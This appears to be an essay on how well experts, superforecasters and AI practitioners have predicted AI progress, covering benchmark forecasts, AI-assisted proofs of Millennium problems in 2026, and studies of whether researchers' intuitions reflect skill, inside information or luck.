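Some early results suggest that the experts were too cautious. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The survey closed on 20 December 2025, and soon afterwards OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. But a reader pointed out that this meant solving 5 of 15 problems. The previous best models had each solved one, and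 together they had solved three different problems. With so few problems, a score can rise sharply without a comparable gain in ability.

The survey of April and May 2026 asked about METR's time horizon at a stricter standard, where the model has to succeed 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. These are the median forecasts from Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026):

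| Group | Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | Year it reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That already exceeded the public's forecast for the whole year and nearly reached the other two forecasts.

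A simple extrapolation would have done at least as well as any of the groups. METR's 50% horizon had been doubling a little less than twice a year. At that rate, the 80% horizon would grow from 1.5 hours in April to a little under 4 hours by the end of December. Growing at the same rate from the May measurement, it would reach 8 hours in early 2027, so superforecasters currently look closer than experts on that question. Experts had done better than superforecasters on the XPT's AI questions.

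Superforecasters also changed their minds more than the experts did. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, their average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040, on a ten-point scale, rose by 0.39, while the experts' rose by 0.20. The superforecasters started lower and ended close to the experts. The organisers plan to compare the groups' accuracy as questions resolve, but no scores seem to have appeared yet.

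### The Millennium Prize question

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous mathematics problems. By August 2025 mathematicians had solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of the other six by 2027, 2030 and 2040.

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' medians as 10%, 20% and 60%. Superforecasters, the public and every category of expert gave similar answers, but individuals disagreed widely. A quarter of the experts put the chance for 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less.

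People who gave low numbers pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium problems in 25 years. They argued that a gifted student can solve an Olympiad question in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas a mathematician can work on a Millennium problem for a whole career without result. They also noted that AI could solve fewer than 10% of the hardest FrontierMath problems. Many thought language models could recombine known methods but could not invent the new concepts that such a proof would need. One expert quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems.

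They also cited the prize rules, which makes the forecasts hard to interpret. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains how the question resolves. The Clay Institute must recognise the solution, which requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. For the Poincaré conjecture, this took more than seven years. If AI only assisted, a panel of five specialists must also agree that its contribution was original and important, and that people probably could not have produced it without AI.

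Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the interview, worked out that a solution would need to appear by the end of 2025 to count by 2027, so he answered 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The median answer for 2027 was 10%, which suggests that many people missed or ignored the rule and answered the more natural question of when AI would find a proof.

If the 2027 question resolves as "no" because of the waiting period, a forecast of 10% will earn an excellent Brier score of 0.01. If the question had been whether AI would help to solve one of the problems by then, the same forecast would earn a terrible score of 0.81. The official score will therefore be a very poor measure of who understood AI.

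The 2030 forecasts are more informative, and Mayland's probability there was twice the median. He had no special knowledge of neural networks. The biggest influence on his forecast was a remark by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. In January 2025, Hassabis said that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the Millennium problems, perhaps within a year or a year and a half. Reporters later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Mayland considered whether Hassabis was exaggerating and decided that the progress was probably real. LEAP's other high forecasters often cited the same remark, while the low forecasters generally didn't mention it or dismissed such statements from companies.

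Metaculus forecasters may have been more optimistic than LEAP. In December 2024, the Metaculus question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* stood at 40%. A month later, *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* stood at 58%. Multiplying the two gives about a 23% chance of a solution by AI before 2028, more than twice LEAP's figure. This assumes that a solution before 2028 was as likely to come from AI as a later one, and the two questions' criteria for a solution may differ from LEAP's.

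### What happened in 2026

OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The period Hassabis predicted had ended about two months earlier, and the solution came from a competitor, but his forecast was still much closer than the typical LEAP expert's. But he was describing work under way in his own company, so his accuracy doesn't show that he had better intuitions about deep learning.

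The Riemann hypothesis was proved two months later. It concerns the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … extended to complex values of s. Riemann proposed in 1859 that, apart from a set of well-understood exceptions, the function equals zero only when the real part of s is ½. This implies that the number of primes up to any large number stays very close to a standard estimate.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with an unreleased version of Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The Hindustan Times reported that two independent groups confirmed the next day that it was correct. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the claim to a wider family of functions.

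There had been warnings that a proof might be coming. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes a failed attempt in August to prove the hypothesis, which still improved a long-standing result about how many of the zeros lie where Riemann said. On 6 October, OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the weaker statement that the zeros all lie at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, said he had never expected to see even that in his lifetime.

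A week before the proof, Metaculus users still expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unsolved until about 2035. In July their forecast had been in the 2040s. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected these figures, thought it slightly unfair to treat them as current opinions, because many users enter a forecast and never update it. He guessed that users really expected a solution somewhat before 2035, but nowhere near as early as 2026.

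Metaculus' related question *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) collects forecasts of when an AI working on its own will settle a Millennium problem and have the result published in a journal. In January 2025 the median of 14 forecasts was December 2033. By June 2026 it had moved to December 2035, although AI had won Olympiad gold in the meantime, and only three more people had made a forecast. Some of the 17 forecasters may not have looked at the question for a year and a half, so the median is weak evidence of what informed people believed.

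LEAP's forecasts were more than a year old by November 2026, so they weren't current either. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that superforecasters had given a 10% chance of another Millennium problem being solved by the end of the year, but LEAP had asked about 2027, and Mayland, who helps run LEAP, took that to mean the end of 2027.

It is unclear whether the Riemann proof will ever count for LEAP. Even if a journal published it at once, the Clay Institute could not recognise it before late 2028. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes Martin Bridson, the institute's president, saying the institute hasn't decided what to do, because it wrote the rules before AI could do such things. The proof might also fail LEAP's requirement that people probably couldn't have produced the result without AI. The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo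 has a draft proof of more than 900 pages that he wrote without AI, though he says it still has problems.

### What mathematicians had expected

Experience with a subject was not always enough to predict what AI would do in it. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had followed AI closely and used it in his own work. When he reviewed the FrontierMath problems in 2024, he thought that the only way to solve them in the near term without a specialist was for someone like a graduate student to work with AI and algebra software. Within about a month, o3 was solving a substantial share of them by itself.

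Tao was further off about the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz quotes him suggesting that a proof needed something beyond current AI and would come in "maybe 2050". He said this 35 days before the proof and ten days after OpenAI announced the quasi-Riemann result. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports the remark as a guess that people and AI together might manage it by 2050, which allows for an earlier proof. Either way, it was a tentative answer, not a careful forecast with a probability.

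His reasoning was sensible. Tao had explained in March that mathematicians value the problem partly because they are fairly sure it requires a new type of mathematics, or a link between previously unconnected areas. Generations of mathematicians had tried the known methods and failed. From this they could judge how hard the problem was for people, but not how hard it would be for a system that could combine far more mathematics than any one person knows. Nobody yet knows whether the proof contains the new ideas Tao expected or a very large combination of old ones.

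Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, has tested AI models for years. According to Mowshowitz, he accepted an offer from Matt Schwartz in December 2024 to bet at even odds on whether anyone would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026. Litt bet against a proof, and Schwartz won $200 about six weeks before the deadline. We can't tell from the odds how unlikely Litt thought a proof was, since anyone who put the chance below 50% would have been happy to take his side. If Schwartz was betting to make money, he needed to think a proof at least as likely as not, but with so little at stake he may have bet just for fun.

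Litt's other bet, made in March 2025, is more informative. He bet Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers on its own as good as the best few of 2025, at a cost comparable to that of human experts. He gave odds of 3 to 1, which made sense only if he was at least 75% confident. In February 2026, Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quoted his statement that he now expected to lose. This was nine months before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, so he changed his mind well before he had to.

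Litt was impressed by the results of First Proof, a test for which 11 researchers set ten small theorems from their own unpublished papers. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that models from OpenAI and Google together solved as many as eight, at least in part, which Litt said was better than he had expected. The best publicly available models had solved only two in the team's own trials, and outsiders who linked several models together solved just one more. A mathematician who judged AI by trying the public models would therefore have badly underestimated what the companies could do.

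People who trained the models left few dated forecasts. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI systems to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including mathematics, by 2027. For mathematics, this forecast now looks much better than LEAP's medians. But it was a sweeping claim from a company with an interest in making it, and it didn't mention any particular problem. As late as August 2026, Anthropic called the request that Claude attempt the Riemann hypothesis "an unreasonable challenge", so the company doesn't appear to have expected the proof three months later.

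The most exact prediction came from a social media post written as fiction. In July 2026, a user called Myk wrote that the Riemann hypothesis would be settled on 21 November, the day the independent groups confirmed the proof. The post also said that Gödel's incompleteness theorem would be overturned the following February. With enough people posting imaginary dates, one was likely to come close.

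After the proof, some forecasters overcorrected, much as AI Digest's respondents had after o3. Within a week, traders on a prediction market raised the chance of somebody settling P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low, but he called the new price an overreaction.

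## Telling skill apart from inside information, prior belief and luck

Nobody would credit Myk with insight for naming the right day for the Riemann proof in a piece of fiction. People are much readier to credit a forecaster who has trained neural networks for years. But an accurate forecast from a practitioner could have at least five explanations, and each gives us a different reason to expect, or not expect, further success:

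| Explanation | What we should see if it is true |
|---|---|
| Tacit skill | The practitioner keeps beating outsiders who have the same data, and can tell which abilities will stall |
| Inside information | The advantage disappears once outsiders see the same results |
| A prior belief that scale works | The practitioner does well when progress is fast, but is just as hopeful about things that stall |
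| Practice at forecasting | Outsiders with the same practice do equally well |
| Luck, with the winners picked afterwards | The practitioner's next forecasts are no better than anyone else's |

Several of these can be true of the same person.

### When intuition deserves trust

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out when professionals' intuitions deserve trust. They expected to disagree, because Klein had studied firefighters and admired their judgment, while Kahneman had spent his career showing how often intuition fails. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman had interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do. He remained just as confident about new candidates after the training school's results showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

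They eventually agreed on two conditions. The surroundings must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the person must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both. Some could spot a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. Researchers who questioned them about particular cases found a range of cues, including some that the medical literature had not yet described. So we shouldn't dismiss an intuition just because the person who has it can't explain it.

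Stock picking and long-range political forecasting don't meet the first condition, so experience doesn't help people much with them. Many professionals are also skilled at only part of their job. For example, weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm. They also warn that confidence is a poor guide to skill, because a skilled intuition and a crude mental shortcut feel the same.

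### What practitioners get to practise

Some of a practitioner's work meets both conditions fairly well. If the loss suddenly jumps during a training run, practitioners might guess that the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) is too high, lower it, and often find out within hours whether they were right. They can also test a small change to the data or the network's design on a small model in a day or so. Someone who does this for years gets hundreds of lessons, and we should expect them to become good at judging whether a run is healthy and whether a small change will help.

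They get far less practice at predicting which abilities will appear at a scale nobody has tried. Someone who worked on every main OpenAI model from GPT-1 to GPT-4 would have seen only three big increases in scale in almost five years. OpenAI also changed the data and training methods along the way, which made it hard to tell what scale alone had done. Abilities may also appear too irregularly for people to learn a pattern, since arithmetic emerged at quite different sizes in OpenAI's and Google's models. Forecasts of when AI will match human workers, such as Karpathy's estimate of a decade, have given forecasters no feedback at all.

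Feedback can also mislead when a prediction affects its own outcome. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who was often right about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He examined them by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands in between, so he was infecting them himself. A milder version of this may have happened with the MATH benchmark. Researchers who thought it was hopeless had little reason to work on it, so the record stayed low, which seemed to confirm their view.

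### Tests of researchers' intuition

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether researchers can predict results in their own field. They took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its safety rules, removed the results, and asked which idea had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks.

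Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, who had written 19 papers each on average, and assigned five to each of five topics. The researchers judged 45 pairs of ideas, spending about nine minutes on each pair. Their majority vote was right for 22 pairs (48.9%), which is about chance. Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it summaries of related papers. It was right for 29 pairs (64.4%). The model also had to pick the same idea when the order was swapped, a check that wasn't applied to the researchers.

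With only 45 pairs, the experts' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 63%, and the gap between them and the model could be luck. But the model also scored 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs, which luck can't plausibly explain. So the pairs contained usable cues that the experts apparently hadn't learned. That would make sense if researchers see the results of only a few ideas a year, while the model trained on thousands. The evidence is weaker for unpublished ideas, where the model got 21 of 33 right (63.6%), because someone guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

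Wen and colleagues also picked out the best researcher on each topic and treated this group's score of 60.0% as a ceiling for human performance. Choosing the winners afterwards inflates their score. If five people each guess nine pairs by tossing a coin, the luckiest will get about 69% right on average. The 60.0% is therefore no sign that any of the 25 had real skill at this task.

These researchers were reading summaries of other people's methods, which differs from the daily work of training networks. *ArchitectureIQ* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to that work. Each question describes an artificial dataset and three recipes for training a network on it. The recipes can differ in the network's design, the procedure that adjusts its weights, and the length of training. Ren and colleagues ran every recipe from ten random starting points and kept only the questions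 with a clear winner.

Ten machine-learning researchers answered 50 questions each. They averaged 51.0%, compared with 33.3% for guessing, so they had some intuition about training. The best scored 66.0%, but even if all ten were equally good, there would be roughly a one in five chance of someone scoring that high. The leading language models scored about 76% on the full set of 500 questions.

Much of this intuition can be put into words. Ren and colleagues fitted a simple decision tree to other questions with known answers. It made at most four checks, mostly comparing learning rates and similar settings, and scored 61.8%. They describe it as close to the researchers' own rules of thumb. An outsider using those checks might therefore have beaten the average researcher. But nobody without a background in machine learning took the test, so we don't know how much of the researchers' 51.0%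 came from hands-on work. The questions also don't cover what happens when a model gets much larger.

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five language models, but no people, to predict how much each of 269 ideas would change a program's score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction of the change right 82% of the time, and its predictions accounted for about half the variation in the results.

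All five models appeared to underestimate large changes. When an idea improved the score by 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted about 1.2. Bansal and colleagues treat this as a flaw, but a forecaster who can account for only half the variation should predict even less, about 1, because the largest changes are usually due partly to factors the forecaster couldn't have known about. Critics of human forecasters can make the same mistake if they look only at the biggest surprises, such as the jump on MATH, where even an ideal forecaster will seem too cautious.

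### Inside information

One XPT participant already knew GPT-4's score on MMLU, which was far above the published record, and recused himself from the MMLU question and some others. The question was about the best score in 2024, and a record can only rise, so he could have ruled out everything below GPT-4's score. If he had answered, his forecast would have been one of the best in the tournament, and anyone who saw only the forecasting scores might have mistaken his inside information for remarkable intuition.

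When he later mentioned staying out, another reader argued that people with secret knowledge should use it, because such contests exist to get accurate forecasts. A third replied that employees and testers should keep the secrets of the company that trusted them. If the aim is to find out whether experience helps, he was right to stay out, because his answer would have made the comparison less informative. But we know about his secret knowledge only because he mentioned it, and others who had such knowledge may have answered.

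To separate skill from inside information, researchers could ask people at OpenAI to predict results for Google's next model, and people at Google to predict results for OpenAI's. Their feel for neural networks should still help them with a rival's model, but most of their inside information wouldn't.

### Belief in scale and practice at forecasting

Anyone who accepted the argument of Gwern's essay in 2020 and expected rapid progress on everything would have done well on most questions since then, even if they had never trained a network. To test whether a forecaster can do more than expect rapid progress everywhere, we need questions about areas where progress was slow. The XPT included such questions about hydrogen and carbon removal, and its experts were too optimistic about both.

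Those experts may not have had much hands-on experience. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, who didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he dealt with only a small fraction of the 169 participants. If his impression was right, the experts' advantage on AI can't have come mainly from having trained models. Computer scientists and economists also give similar forecasts in LEAP, which fits the idea that beliefs about AI depend more on what people read than on what they have built.

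Practice at forecasting is the most likely reason Steinhardt improved between 2021 and 2022, because he can't have learned that much more about neural networks in eleven months.

### How many lucky records to expect

If 1,000 people make forecasts about AI and each has a 5% chance of getting a striking record just by guessing, about 50 will have one. Interviewers will seek out those 50, many of whom will sincerely believe they foresaw what happened. Kahneman and Klein describe the same illusion of skill among people who succeed by chance, and say the financial industry is full of examples.

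Suppose 20 of the 1,000 forecasters are skilled and have a 50% chance of a striking record, while the other 980 have a 5% chance of getting one by luck. We'd expect about 10 skilled people and 49 lucky ones to have such a record, so someone with one is only about 17% likely to be skilled. If all 59 then make a new set of equally hard forecasts, about 5 of the skilled people and 2 or 3 of the lucky ones will succeed again. Someone who succeeds both times is about 67% likely to be skilled.

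The calculation assumes that the two sets of forecasts are independent, which is rarely true in AI. If 50 people had always guessed "sooner than people think", they would all look skilled now, but none of them would if progress had stalled.

### An outsider's forecast of 2026

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, a story about AI in each year from 2022 to 2026. He had been a philosophy PhD student and had then worked at two research organisations, AI Impacts and the Center on Long-Term Risk. He joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, according to TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo*. He therefore wrote the story as an outsider who followed the field closely.

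These are its main forecasts:

| Year | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies turn large models into chatbots that are fun but erratic | Right: OpenAI released ChatGPT in November |
| 2023 | Revenue is high enough to recoup training costs within about a year | Right: OpenAI's revenue reached about $2 billion a year |
| 2023 | Self-driving cars still seem far off | Too pessimistic: Waymo was already carrying passengers without drivers |
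| 2024 | The largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ operations | Close: xAI's Grok-2 used about 3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2024 | The US and China fight over chips, with export controls | Right, but the US controls came in late 2022 |
| 2024 | New factories start to end the chip shortage | Wrong |
| 2024 | Excitement fades and chatbots gain users more slowly | Wrong |
| 2025 | AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts | Too late: Meta's Cicero did so in 2022, playing anonymously |
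| 2025 | Developers focus on making models run for longer before answering, instead of making them bigger | Right |
| 2026 | AI assistants finally do valuable work | Right |
| 2026 | Developers build these assistants by training models on games | Wrong: they used coding, mathematics and web research |
| 2026 | AI propaganda and censorship split the internet into political territories | Mostly wrong |

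The forecast about running models for longer is the most impressive. Three years before o1-preview, Kokotajlo expected developers to have models write notes to themselves and to combine several models into what he called "bureaucracies", which is close to how reasoning models and teams of agents work. But he didn't foresee how good these models would become at mathematics, which he hardly mentions in the story.

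*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024. By its yearly figures, 19 were right, 9 were partly right or ambiguous, and 7 were wrong. (Its printed totals for the last two groups are each one too low.) The share that was fully right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. These grades are rough. The grader spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after hearing from Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo. Some of the predictions were easy, such as "the hype is building". The grader thought the technical predictions did better than those about society, and the table above suggests the same.

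Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he made his predictions by asking what people could do with existing technology, and then what the obvious next step would be. For example, if a model can predict text, developers can train it to hold a conversation, and then to write out its thinking to reach a better answer. He predicted the size of the models by extending trends from Ajeya Cotra's work. He said he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

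Luck probably doesn't explain the rest. Very few people published anything as detailed in 2021, so there wasn't a large pool of stories from which to pick the most accurate. But the predictions aren't independent, since several of them followed from Kokotajlo's guess that language models would become chatbots and then agents. His information was mostly public. He later wrote that what he saw at OpenAI accounted for less than half of his subsequent shift towards earlier dates.

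His next big forecast, *AI 2027*, gives a second test. He and several co-authors published it in April 2025, and it described rapid progress towards AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at roughly 65% of the speed in the scenario. Kokotajlo runs that organisation, so the grading was candid but not independent. He was again right about the direction, but this time he was too optimistic about the speed. He made this forecast after about two years at OpenAI, so that experience evidently didn't make his dates exact.

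People who treat the 2021 story as proof of Kokotajlo's foresight are also judging only the years he published. He had a draft for 2027 in which AI takes over the world, but he found it hard to write and left it out. He later disclosed this because he thought many readers had agreed with the story without noticing where it was heading.

### The best defence of tacit skill

A practitioner could reasonably object that these tests make people answer every question, while a good expert knows which ones to skip. *SciPredict* (2026) offers some support for this from the natural sciences. Experts predicted the results of experiments and rated how predictable each one was. They were right only about 20% of the time overall, roughly the same as leading AI models. Their accuracy was 80% on the questions they rated most predictable and 5% on those they rated least predictable. The models' ratings showed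 no such link to accuracy.

If practitioners are like this, their confident forecasts could deserve a lot of weight even if their average record is poor. But there can't be many such forecasts, because experts who are right 20% of the time overall can be right 80% of the time on at most a quarter of the questions.

Some practitioners seem to have known their limits. Ganguli and colleagues admitted that they couldn't predict specific abilities, and that assessment has held up well. But Hinton's forecast about radiologists and LeCun's about the object on the table were confident and wrong, and neither man had ever had much feedback on questions of that kind. In these three cases, what the forecasters had been able to practise would have been a better guide than how sure they were.

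Researchers identified the cues behind the nurses' skill by questioning them carefully, then used those cues to train other nurses. The same method could test for skill in the people who run the largest training runs, though nobody seems to have tried it. If they have a similar skill, careful questioning should reveal the cues they use, and newcomers who learn those cues should start to predict better.

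A lab could also test its practitioners directly. Before a large run, it could give the results from its smaller models to its own practitioners, statisticians who have never trained a network, and experienced forecasters. Each person would predict the new model's score on 50 tasks and mark the predictions they felt sure of. If the practitioners beat both the other groups and a fitted curve, inside information couldn't explain it, because everyone would have had the same data. OpenAI's registered forecast for GPT-4 partly resembled this test, but it came from a formula and there were no competing forecasts.
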